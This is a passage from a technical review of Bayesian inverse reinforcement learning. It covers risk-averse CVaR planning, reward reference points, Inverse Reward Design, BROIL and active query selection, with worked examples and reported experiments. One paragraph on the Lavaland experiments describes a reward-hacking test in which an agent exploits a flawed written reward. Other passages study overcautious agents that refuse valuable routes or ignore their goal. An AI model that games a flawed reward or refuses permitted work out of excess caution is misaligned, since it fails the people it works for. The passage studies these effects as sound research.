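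- The familiar route now has a standard deviation of 3 and a CVaR of −2.06 × 3 = −6.19.
- The shortcut has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) = 3.16 and a CVaR of 1 − 2.06 × 3.16 = −5.52.

The penalty for crossing the unseen feature has fallen from 2.06 to 0.33, and the agent takes the shortcut. In general, an offset with standard deviation τ gives a penalty of

2.06(√(σ² + τ²) − τ).

With g = 1 and σ = 1, the agent's choice changes when τ passes 0.79. As τ grows further, the penalty approaches zero and the agent acts as if it were risk-neutral.

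This happens because CVaR is computed over a different set of bad cases for each route. Without the offset, the shortcut's worst cases are those in which the unseen feature has a very negative weight. With the offset, they are mostly cases in which every route is bad, and the unseen feature's weight averages only −0.65 in them. The offset has this effect because its value is uncertain; a known constant would shift every route's CVaR equally.

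Such offsets arise whenever the prior leaves V free. If a policy starts in state s₀ and continues forever, the shaping terms in its discounted return cancel in pairs on average:

V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + … = V(s₀).

In the demonstrator's own environment, the return of every policy is therefore its return under the advantages plus V(s₀), a common offset that can be large. In the two-room world with σ = 1, V(cold) and V(warm) each had a standard deviation of about 5 even after unlimited data. If V is independent of an unseen feature whose weight has standard deviation 1, an offset of that size reduces the penalty for crossing that feature to 0.20. So when the observer is less sure about the general level of ordinary rewards, the unintended effect is that the agent becomes bolder about unfamiliar ones.

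If the demonstrations determine every advantage and the environment stays the same, uncertainty about V(s₀) lowers the CVaR of all policies by the same amount, so the risk-averse agent chooses the same policy as a risk-neutral agent. The offset matters when something else is also uncertain, such as an unseen feature or the advantages in states that the demonstrator rarely visited.

### Inverse Reward Design

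Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into the offset problem in *Inverse Reward Design* when they tried to make a robot cautious about terrain its designer had forgotten. In their example, the designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well in a training environment with only these types of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice's reward function gives it no reason to avoid.

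They propose treating the written reward, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what Alice wants instead of as its definition. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that optimizes the proxy in the training environment. If Alice's true weights are w, the probability that she writes this proxy is

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where β now measures how good she is at designing rewards. The normalizing constant sums over all the proxies she might have written and depends on w. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of them, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which amounts to pretending that the robot has seen β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃ and running inverse reinforcement learning on them.

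The training environment has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the probability of the proxy. Given the other weights, the lava weight therefore has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior, as does any unidentified part of a reward.

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland, with training maps that were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass and test maps that had 5 per cent lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain type. One tested side effects by including lava only in the test maps. Another tested reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the written reward. The robot had two sensors whose readings agreed during training, but on lava in the test maps, the first gave the reading for grass and the second gave the reading for the target. In the harder versions, the robot saw only a 50-dimensional observation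 of each square, and lava produced observations unlike those of the familiar terrains. Alice's proxy came either from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of familiar terrain or from a classifier trained to recognize the three types she had thought of.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The risk-averse robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that optimized the proxy literally, in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking tests. Results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because a classifier that has never seen lava will sometimes label a lava square as the target. This measure doesn't penalize excessive caution, since a robot that avoided every unfamiliar square would score perfectly even if some were valuable.

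### Rewards need a reference point

In the paper's appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why the first version of this planner could fail. They prove that adding a constant vector φ₀ to the features in the training environment changes neither the posterior over w nor the best policy for the mean reward. But it adds w·φ₀ to each route's value, and this amount varies across samples of w, so φ₀ introduces an uncertain common offset that changes a risk-averse choice. The robot's behavior then depends on how the programmer encodes the features.

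A worst-case planner's choice between two actions can depend on which one is assigned a reward of zero, even when the beliefs about the two actions stay the same. If we shift the features so that those of action 2 are all zero, action 2 is worth 0 under every weight vector. The planner then chooses action 2 unless action 1 is better under every sampled weight vector. Suppose three samples put the advantage of action 1 over action 2 at 3, 1 and −1. With action 2 as the zero point, the worst case for action 1 is −1, so the planner chooses action 2. With action 1 as the zero point, action 2 is worth −3, −1 or 1, so its worst case is −3 and the planner chooses action 1.

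Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the planner must compare rewards with something, and test three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Giving it the same value under every sampled reward makes the robot try to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The feature counts from training.** The robot then falls back on matching what it would have encountered when optimizing the proxy in the training environment.
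- **All other trajectories.** For each sampled w, the planner subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ) over trajectories. What remains is the log-probability of the chosen trajectory for a soft-optimal agent with weights w, so the robot looks for trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every w.

The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were so similar that the robot could usually find a route like those from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

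The planner can also take the minimum over sampled rewards either once for a whole trajectory or separately at every step. The stepwise minimum is more pessimistic because it can combine penalties from different samples, even when no single sample contains them all. Suppose one sample gives ice a weight of −1 and mud a weight of 1, while the other sample reverses them. A route that crosses one square of each is worth 0 under both samples, but its stepwise minimum is −2.

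In their preliminary comparison, the stepwise minimum was substantially more robust than the trajectory minimum, and the choice between them made a bigger difference than the choice of reference point. They attribute the gap in robustness to approximate inference. With the stepwise minimum, one sample with a bad weight for lava is enough to keep the robot off lava, whereas the trajectory minimum needs a single sample with bad weights for all the dangerous terrain types. If that explanation is right, the extra pessimism compensated for having too few samples, and it might make the policy worse when the posterior is accurate.

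### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning only for the worst case can produce absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, lets the user choose a compromise. It maximizes

λE[ψ(π,R)] + (1 − λ)CVaR[ψ(π,R)],

where ψ measures how well policy π does under reward R, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent plans with the posterior mean, and at λ = 0 it cares only about the tail.

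In the shortcut example without an offset, this objective equals g − 2.06(1 − λ)σ, so λ and σ affect the choice only through the product (1 − λ)σ. For example, an agent with λ = 0.5 and σ = 2 makes the same decision as one with λ = 0 and σ = 1. Choosing a moderate λ therefore doesn't determine how cautious the agent will be without a justified choice of σ.

Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. They describe a policy by its discounted visit counts u(s,a) for each state and action. The return under a sampled reward Rᵢ is then the weighted sum Rᵢ·u. They also use a definition of CVaR that works for a finite set of samples. If pᵢ is the probability of sample i and 1 − α is the fraction that counts as the tail, the program is to maximize

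λΣpᵢRᵢ·u + (1 − λ)[t − Σpᵢzᵢ/(1 − α)]

over u, t and z, subject to zᵢ ≥ t − Rᵢ·u and zᵢ ≥ 0. At the solution, t marks the edge of the tail and zᵢ is how far sample i falls below it. The visit counts must also be nonnegative and consistent with the transitions, meaning that the count for each state equals its starting probability plus γ times the expected arrivals from other visits. Dividing each u(s,a) by the total for its state gives the policy. A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

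The resulting policy is often random, because randomizing can hedge between possible rewards. In the earlier example with swapped destinations, going right was worth a and going left was worth 1 − a. Under the Gaussian prior with σ = 1, a had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so going right has a CVaR of −0.83 and going left has a CVaR of −0.93. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected return of 0.5 whatever the value of a, so its CVaR is also 0.5, and at λ = 0 the agent tosses the coin. This protects the average return over many tosses, but in any single run the agent still goes either left or right.

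### Absolute return or regret?

Brown and colleagues offer two versions of ψ. The first is the policy's return, ρ(π,R). The second is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, ρ(π,R) − ρ(π_E,R), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. This difference is the negative of the policy's regret relative to the demonstrator. For the second version, the linear program uses u − u_E in place of u, where u_E contains the demonstrator's visit counts.

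The second version removes the common offset. If the agent and the demonstrator start in the same state of the same environment and the returns cover the same horizon, V(s₀) appears in both returns and cancels. If the demonstrator took the familiar route in the shortcut example, the shortcut's margin is g + w. Its CVaR is again 1 − 2.06 = −1.06, so the agent refuses the shortcut whether τ is 0, 3 or 300.

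Using regret doesn't remove the dependence on scale. The margin still contains w, and with σ = 0.4 instead of 1, its CVaR is 0.17 and the agent crosses. Regret also doesn't fully remove V in a new environment, where the correction for changed destinations differs between policies. Comparing policies with the demonstrator also favours the demonstrator's behaviour, just as the zero point favoured one of the two actions. This seems reasonable if the demonstrator was competent, but it is a further assumption. The comparison affects the choice of policy only through the CVaR term, because in the expected-return term the demonstrator's average return is the same constant for every policy and, as Brown and colleagues note, can be dropped from the program.

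Brown and colleagues compared the two versions in a small grid, where the agent saw one demonstration that kept to white squares, avoided red ones and left through an exit. The demonstration did not show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crossed red squares. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and defined the tail as the worst 5 per cent. The agent that planned with the mean reward took the shortcut through red. At λ = 0, the regret version avoided red completely, but the absolute version still crossed one red square. Some reward functions in the posterior penalise white squares heavily and red ones only slightly more. A long detour over white has a very low return under these functions, so they strongly affect the absolute version. The demonstrator also loses reward on white squares, so the same functions matter less when the agent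 compares itself with the demonstrator.

Two agents with the same posterior and the same λ behaved differently because of the reference point. The experiment doesn't show which was right, because Brown and colleagues chose not to assume a true reward and instead compared the policies across the posterior. That comparison can show that a method optimizes its objective well, but it can't reveal a bad prior. They also scaled every sampled weight vector to length 1, reasoning that scaling doesn't affect the optimal policy. For a risk-averse agent, however, scaling each sample separately can change the policy, because it changes how much each sampled reward contributes to the tail.

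A second experiment used no demonstrations, so the prior alone determined the distribution over rewards. A factory has machines that age through four states, and in each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement had a Gaussian cost. Doing nothing had a gamma-distributed cost, which was low on average but had a tail that lengthened as the machine aged. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and CVaR at the worst 1 per cent, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave slightly lower expected returns but much better returns in the worst cases. The costs are in money and a factory may have records of past breakdowns, so the prior's scale and zero point can both be based on facts, which is rarely possible for a reward weight on lava. However, the worst 1 per cent of 2,000 samples is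 only 20 rewards, so the result depends on how well the gamma distribution describes rare breakdowns.

### Larger environments

A linear program needs a finite list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace it with gradient ascent on the policy's parameters. At each step, the agent runs its current policy and scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward. It finds the edge of the tail, t, from these scores and then updates the policy. In the update, sampled reward i has the weight

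pᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) if the policy's return under it is at or below t, and pᵢλ otherwise.

With λ = 0.5 and a tail of 5 per cent, a reward in the tail has 21 times the influence of an equally probable one outside it. Training becomes unstable when λ is near 0, because the agent learns from a few rewards that can change from one update to the next. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a worse expected return and CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

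In that task, the robot could cut through grey regions on the way to its goal. Crossing them had an expected bonus of 5, but a 5 per cent chance of being worth −500. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign.) With a high λ the robot drove straight through, and with a low λ it took a longer path around almost all of the grey.

A test with a robot arm is closer to the shortcut example. The agent learned from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered a certain region of the table. In the test, that region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. Each sampled reward had a weight for the target and one for the region, scaled to a combined length of 1. The weight on the target was strongly positive in all the samples, while the weight on the region varied from −1 to 1. That is the widest range the normalization allows, so the normalization determined the worst penalty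 the agent considered for entering the region.

| Method | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior-mean reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Policy-gradient BROIL (λ = 0.15) | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The cautious agent avoided the region without reaching the target any less, although the number of steps at the target has standard deviations of 30 to 70. The mean-reward agent entered the region because its mean weight there was positive. Since the demonstrations contained no information about the region, that positive value must come from the prior or from sampling error. A prior mean slightly below zero might also have kept this agent out, without any risk aversion.

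The cautious agent also scored higher in two other tests. In one, a robot had to pick up trash while staying out of a grey border, and three comparisons left it unclear whether picking up trash or simply being in the white area was rewarded. The cautious agent, trained with policy-gradient BROIL, collected 8.4 pieces on average, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the mean reward. Javed and colleagues explain that the cautious agent tries to satisfy several plausible rewards at once, so standing in the white area isn't enough. In the Atari game Boxing, it scored 23.9, and none of the five alternatives scored above 1.7. They report the best value of λ for each test (0.8 and 0.3), but someone who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ that way.

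Bajgar and colleagues tested CVaR planning on the 100 random grids described earlier, where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. They defined the tail as the worst 10 per cent of the posterior. The last two columns evaluate all the policies under the accurate sampler's posterior.

| Posterior used for planning | Objective | True return | Expected return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
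| Accurate sampler | mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate sampler | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Q-based approximation | mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Q-based approximation | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the accurate sampler, risk aversion lowered expected return by 4.4 points and improved the tail by 2.2. With the Q-based approximation, it lowered expected return by 16.8 points and improved the tail by only 0.7, which is well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues think this suggests that their approximation is less accurate in the tails than at the mean. AVRIL gained the most from risk aversion, because its mean reward was so misleading that hedging against it helped.

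Bajgar and colleagues drew the rewards in this experiment from a Gaussian with mean −1 and used the same Gaussian as the observer's prior. The prior's scale was therefore right, and the results don't show what happens when it is wrong. Their example with one unknown square gives some idea. The square's reward has a prior standard deviation of 10, and a planner that subtracts two standard deviations from each Q-value avoids the square. Going through it has an advantage of 2.8 under the mean reward, and the unknown reward comes one step later, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.8. If nothing else were uncertain, the planner would go through whenever the posterior standard deviation of the square's reward was below 2.8/(2 × 0.8) = 1.75.

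### Unknown things can also be good

A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar things whether they are lava or, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "a giant pot of gold". The Gaussian prior in the shortcut example makes the two equally likely. With g = 1 and σ = 1, the agent refuses the shortcut even though there is an 84 per cent probability that it is better than the familiar route.

Brown and colleagues would answer that the right amount of caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner needs little caution around an unfamiliar floor pattern. Their λ lets the user express this difference. The user could also express it through the prior, by giving unknown objects on roads a lower mean or a wider spread than unknown floor patterns. This would make the user's beliefs about each explicit.

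Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer. This addresses the source of the problem, because the answer provides information that the demonstrations lack. The agent can't get this information by trying the shortcut once, although it could learn about uncertain transitions that way. In inverse reinforcement learning it never observes the reward, so after crossing the unknown feature it still doesn't know whether that was good.

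*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends Active Inverse Reward Design, in which a person chooses which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour in a training environment. Liampas asks each question across a batch of environments, updates the posterior after each answer and carries it over to the next batch. A risk-averse planner controls the agent until the answers have determined the reward.

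In his 12 × 12 grid worlds, the method with a single environment came close to the best policy after about 50 questions but never identified the reward completely. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 updates, where each answer in each environment counts as one update. When he introduced new features with every batch, it needed about 40 updates. In this test, while the agent was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's returns had about half the variance of an ordinary planner's. Once the answers had settled the reward, the two planners performed equally well. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, so these figures are weak evidence of how well people would answer them. A person would also have to answer every question separately for each environment in the batch.

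Before the answers came in, the cautious agent often stayed near its starting point and ignored its goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". He compared planners that use the worst of 10 or 100 samples with planners that subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected reward, and found the best balance when he subtracted the variance once. Unlike CVaR, this rule can change the agent's choice when all rewards are rescaled. If g = 1 and σ = 0.8, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and the agent takes it. If we double all the rewards, the shortcut is worth 2 − 2.56 = −0.56 and the agent refuses it, although only the units have changed. An independent offset common to all routes adds the same variance to each, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

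Answering questions also takes a person's time, so the agent has to decide which to ask. A wide posterior for a reward is a poor guide to that choice, because much of the width may not affect what the agent does. Some methods instead choose questions using a value-at-risk bound on how much the policy could lose.

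## How can uncertainty be measured over behaviour instead of reward numbers?

Suppose a learner can pick a state and ask the demonstrator what to do there. If it always asks about the reward with the largest posterior variance, it can keep asking about the same reward indefinitely and learn almost nothing more. In the example with one state and two actions, r₂ was almost as uncertain after 10,000 choices as after 100.

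A more careful learner asks whichever question it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the reward the most. It won't ask questions just to narrow V given A, because no answer changes p(V | A). But it can still waste questions on the advantages, because once it knows which action is best in a state, learning by how much may not change what it does. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes learning the reward from learning a policy that performs well. Someone who studies the motivation of mice in a maze wants to know the reward itself, while someone who trains a robot mainly wants the policy.

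The table compares several ways to choose a question. Each of three states has two actions, with γ = 0 and β = 1. The learner has independent Gaussian beliefs about each state's margin, which is how much better action 1 is than action 2. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is, and the information in a question is the expected fall in entropy after the answer. Both are calculated with natural logarithms.

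| | State X | State Y | State Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of action 1 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 0.05 ± 0.2 | exactly 0 |
| Probability that action 2 is better | 0.1% | 40% | 0 |
| Information about the reward | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the choice probability | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Entropy of the next choice | 0.49 | 0.6928 | 0.6931 |
| Regret at the 95% level | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Information about which action is better | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0 |

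Only an answer in Y is likely to improve the agent's decisions. A learner that chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty about the reward asks in X instead, because the margin there is more uncertain, even though the best action is almost certain.

### A flat prior on rewards is not flat on policies

Large uncertainty about the reward can coexist with near certainty about behaviour. Conversely, a prior that looks neutral about rewards can rule out some behaviour before any observation. Suppose a single weight w has a uniform prior on [−1, 1], and three actions have features −1, 0 and 1, so their rewards are −w, 0 and w. The third action is best if w is positive, and the first is best if w is negative. The second action is never strictly best, and it ties with the others only at w = 0, which has probability zero. The prior probabilities that each action is best are therefore 50, 0 and 50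 per cent.

No other prior density on w would help, because the middle action's reward is always the average of the other two. A Boltzmann demonstrator would choose it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βw) + e^(−βw)),

which is at most one third. If a demonstrator chooses the middle action 90 times out of 100 and each of the others 5 times, the likelihood is highest at w = 0. The observer would conclude that this demonstrator is indifferent between the three actions, although it clearly prefers one of them. If each action instead had its own independent uniform reward, each would be best with probability one third.

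A uniform prior over rewards can favour some behaviours over others. In Choi and Kim's five-state chain, with a uniform prior on both unknown rewards, the policy that takes a₁ everywhere has a prior probability of 13 per cent. The policies that take a₂ in only the first one, two or three states have 3, 4 and 10 per cent respectively, and the policy that takes a₂ everywhere has 70 per cent. These probabilities differ only because each policy is optimal over a different-sized area of the square of possible rewards.

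### Entropy of actions

According to Bajgar and colleagues, Lopes and colleagues introduced active inverse reinforcement learning in 2009. Their learner asks in the state s with the largest value of

H(Π_s | D),

where Π_s is the list of the demonstrator's action probabilities in s and H is the entropy of the learner's beliefs about that list. Equivalent rewards give the same action probabilities, so this measure ignores V. But it counts uncertainty about exact probabilities even when the best action is clear. In the table it prefers X to Y, since the choice probability is more uncertain in X.

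In 2023, Kweon and colleagues proposed a method in which the learner requests whole trajectories. The method predicts the demonstrator's trajectory from each possible starting state and sums the entropy of the next action at each step. This measure mixes the learner's ignorance with the demonstrator's randomness. In Z, the learner already knows that both actions are equally good, so a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses each with equal probability and the entropy stays at its maximum of log 2 = 0.6931, however many demonstrations the learner receives. Bajgar and colleagues show that this can stop learning in a grid with a "jail" square that no action leaves, because the learner keeps requesting demonstrations that start in the jail and contain no information.

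### Value at risk of regret

Regret avoids both problems. For a policy π, a reward R and a starting state s, it is

Z = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s).

Within a class of equivalent rewards, both terms of the regret contain the same V(s), which cancels. Regret in the demonstrator's environment therefore depends only on the advantages. The α-value-at-risk of the policy's loss Z is the smallest z such that the loss is at most z with probability at least α. Unlike CVaR, it does not depend on how large the losses beyond z are.

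*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates this number by drawing N rewards from the posterior, calculating the policy's regret under each and sorting the results. To allow for sampling error, it takes a value slightly above the α-quantile. With N = 1,000, α = 0.95 and 95 per cent confidence, it uses the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th.

The resulting bounds were much tighter than an older bound by Syed and Schapire, which does not use a posterior. In 200 random 9 × 9 grids, with a single demonstration, the new bound exceeded the true regret by an average of 0.94, compared with 143 for the older bound. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight. With nine demonstrations, the average excess was 0.13 for the new bound and 48 for the older one. The true regret was below the new bound in 98 per cent of cases.

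Part of this improvement depends on the prior. The older bound holds for any reward weights of the allowed size, while the new one gives the least weight to rewards that are improbable under the posterior. In the experiment, the true weights were drawn uniformly from the same surface as the observer's uniform prior, so the prior was correct by design. The paper leaves the effects of other priors to future work.

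A more realistic comparison used a driving simulator and one demonstration of driving without collisions. The value-at-risk bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoids other cars, 1.09 for one that ignores them and 2.44 for one that tries to hit them. A worst-case bound based on how often each feature occurred ranked the policy that avoids other cars last, because it preferred the right lane while the demonstrator changed lanes at random. Collisions were rarer than visits to lanes, so differences in lane use largely determined the worst-case bound.

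*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the bound to choose questions, in a method called ActiveVaR. The learner plans with the MAP reward, calculates the value at risk for each starting state and asks for the correct action in the state where the value at risk is largest. It stops when the largest value at risk falls below a threshold ε. In the table, the learner asks about Y, the only state where the value at risk isn't zero.

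One weakness of ActiveVaR, which Bajgar and colleagues point out, is that regret from a starting state may come from a choice the agent makes later. Suppose every action in s₀ leads to fork A or fork B with equal probability, and at each fork there is an independent 4 per cent chance that the agent's choice loses 10. The 95 per cent value at risk is 0 at both forks, because 4 per cent is less than 5. From s₀, the probability that at least one fork is bad is 7.8 per cent, so with γ = 0.9 the value at risk there is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. ActiveVaR therefore queries the demonstrator in s₀, where the choice makes no difference. The answer doesn't change the posterior, so ActiveVaR repeats the same query. Asking for a whole trajectory would solve this, since the demonstrator would soon reach a fork.

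### Information about the best policy

Bajgar and colleagues look instead at the agent's immediate regret, V*(s) − Q*(s,π(s)), which is the loss from one choice followed by optimal behaviour. They compare the agent's action with each alternative and label the result "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if it is better by less than ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise. If E contains these labels for all states and actions, their criterion, PAC-EIG, chooses the starting state s₀ that maximizes

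I(τ; E | s₀, D),

the information that the demonstrated trajectory τ is expected to give about E. The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). An agent that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step therefore loses less than ε in total.

This criterion ignores how much better the best action is in X and ties like the one in Z. Bajgar and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations the learner needs before its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrators. The learner calculates the probability from its own posterior, so the guarantee depends on the prior and the likelihood.

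Lindner and colleagues proposed a related method in 2021 for learners that can ask about rewards or compare trajectories. Their learner finds policies that might still be optimal and asks the question that is most informative about the difference between the returns of two of them:

I(answer; G(π₁) − G(π₂) | D),

where G is a policy's return. An uncertain reward that both policies collect equally often cancels out of the difference, so the learner has no reason to ask about it.

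Ellis and colleagues (2024) let the researcher define when two rewards are similar, for instance when they rank behaviours in the same order. The learner then chooses the question that is expected to leave the remaining plausible rewards most similar. In the three-action example, w = 0.3 and w = 0.9 rank the actions identically, so a learner that compares rewards by their rankings wouldn't try to distinguish between them. If similarity were instead defined by choice probabilities, the learner would have a reason to distinguish between them.

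### How much does the criterion matter in experiments?

Brown and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with the 2009 entropy method in 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, and ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster. One of their examples shows why. The agent could not avoid crossing a blue feature from any square on the right-hand side. After its first query there, ActiveVaR selected a square next to a yellow feature, while the entropy method selected another square next to blue.

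In the second test, the robot showed a trajectory and the person marked its good and bad parts. This time ActiveVaR led to worse policies than ARC for the same number of questions. ARC, a method by Cui and Niekum, looks for information about the reward without considering the robot's policy. But it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

Learning about the reward thus often improves the policy too. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that an information-based criterion lowered the entropy of the posterior and improved the agent's performance in grids. Improvement in both is plausible when many states share a few features, because the same weights then affect many decisions. The three states in the table are independent, which is the least favourable case for a reward-based criterion.

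The quality of the posterior can matter more than the choice between criteria. Bajgar and colleagues tested this with QVIRL, their Q-based variational approximation. They let a learner ask for up to 30 trajectories of five steps in random grids, always using information about the reward to choose the starting state. The learner did nearly as well with QVIRL as with an accurate sampler, but with AVRIL, an older approximation, it stopped improving after about ten questions. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, they tested QVIRL with two criteria, information about the reward and ActiveVaR. Averaged over ten runs, both did much better than asking at random. The grids and the landing task each had one fixed set of dynamics, so neither experiment tests whether the agent would still behave well under different dynamics.

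### Priors that treat equivalent rewards as one

Choosing better questions does not correct an uneven prior over policies. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) work with a finite sample of possible rewards and treat two as redundant if they have the same optimal actions in every state. They keep one and add the other's prior probability to it, so each remaining hypothesis represents a different policy.

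Pooling probability in this way preserves the reward prior's weighting of the policies. In the five-state chain, the five policies still have prior probabilities of 13, 3, 4, 10 and 70 per cent. Deleting the duplicates without adding up their probabilities, then treating those left as equally likely, would give each policy 20 per cent.

In the simpler version of Melo and Lopes's algorithm, the learner asks which action is best in the state where its top candidate has the lowest probability of being best. With error-free answers, the chain needs only three questions. The learner first asks in s₄, where a₂ has a 70 per cent chance of being best. If the answer is a₁, the most uncertain state is s₂, where a₁ now has a 53 per cent chance. If the answer is a₁ again, one more question in s₁ settles the policy. Melo and Lopes prove that, under certain conditions, the number of questions grows only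 with the logarithm of the number of policies, even if some answers are wrong.

The method works well in the chain because only five of the 32 possible policies can be strictly optimal under the assumed rewards, so the learner can use an answer in one state to learn about others. Melo and Lopes note that choosing questions carefully helps little if the rewards are flexible enough to allow every policy. The learner then has to ask about every state.

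### Priors on how good the demonstrator is

A researcher can also begin with the policy. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) use a joint prior in which the reward comes first and the policy follows from a Boltzmann rule with an uncertain β. They mention in a footnote that one could instead put a prior on how close to optimal the policy is. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) develop this idea in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* because they find the Boltzmann rule awkward and hard to justify.

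Their model has a prior on policies and a prior on ε, the most that the demonstrator's policy loses in any state. The demonstrations update the probabilities of the policies. For a given π and ε, the probability that the reward lies in a set B is

λ(B ∩ R_ε^π) / λ(R_ε^π),

where R_ε^π is the set of rewards under which π loses less than ε everywhere, and λ measures the size of a set of rewards.

Dividing by λ(R_ε^π) makes the policy's prior probability independent of the size of its region. In the chain, the researcher can give each of the five policies a prior probability of 20 per cent even though their regions differ greatly in area. In the three-action example, the middle action can have a prior probability of one third. Only rewards with |w| < ε explain it, so an observer who sees only the middle action still concludes that the demonstrator cares little about the feature. The prior on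 policies removes the bias against the middle action, but it can't add a reward that makes that action clearly best.

The choice among equivalent rewards depends on the measure λ, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe as an unnormalised prior on rewards. They allow any measure. Two observers who agree completely about the policy can still report different rewards if one measures the size of sets of rewards by area in r and the other by area in log r.

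In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's experiments, starting with policies was much more efficient when demonstrations were long, because the algorithm could sample policies directly from the posterior. They also found that when tasks differed, learning a shared prior across them worked better than assuming one reward for all. None of these experiments varies λ while keeping the prior on policies fixed.

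### The ρ-projection

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, also merge equivalent rewards, but to find high-likelihood rewards while solving as few planning problems as possible. A Gaussian process predicts the likelihood of untried rewards. A standard kernel assumes that only rewards with nearby parameters have similar likelihoods, but equivalent rewards have the same likelihood even when their parameters are far apart.

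They therefore describe each reward by how it ranks the demonstrated trajectory τ against randomly chosen trajectories τ′ with the same starting state and length:

ρ_τ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))],

where R(τ) is the discounted sum of rewards along τ. With several demonstrations, each reward becomes a list of such numbers, and the kernel measures distances between the lists.

The shaping terms again cancel in pairs, so they add only V(s₀) − γᴸV(s_L) to the return of a trajectory with L steps. All the trajectories start in s₀, so V(s₀) cancels in the fraction. The other term shrinks as L grows, and Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards have the same projection in the limit of infinitely long trajectories. For finite trajectories, the projections are equal if all the trajectories end in the same state or if both rewards depend only on the state.

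Suppose a demonstrator in the two-room world leaves the cold room and then stays warm, while the alternative trajectory stays cold throughout. With two steps, ρ is 0.71 under the reward for being warm, 0.85 under the penalty for ending in the cold and above 0.999 under the reward for leaving the cold room. The projection therefore gives different values for three equivalent rewards. If the alternative trajectory instead waits one step and then moves to the warm room, both trajectories end in the same place and ρ is 0.71 for all three rewards.

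The number of steps needed depends on the discount factor γ. After 50 steps, γᴸ is 0.005 for γ = 0.9 but 0.61 for γ = 0.99. The shaping terms also cancel exactly only if they use the next state actually reached. When transitions are random and rewards are written as R(s,a), each shaping term contains an average over next states, so the terms cancel only on average.

The projection reduced the number of iterations the search needed. On a model of the Börlange road network, the search with the projection reached the expert's performance after 2 iterations on average, compared with 9.5 with a standard kernel and 98 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In a small grid, it succeeded in 70 per cent of runs after 16 iterations on average, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning succeeded in 80 per cent but needed 631.

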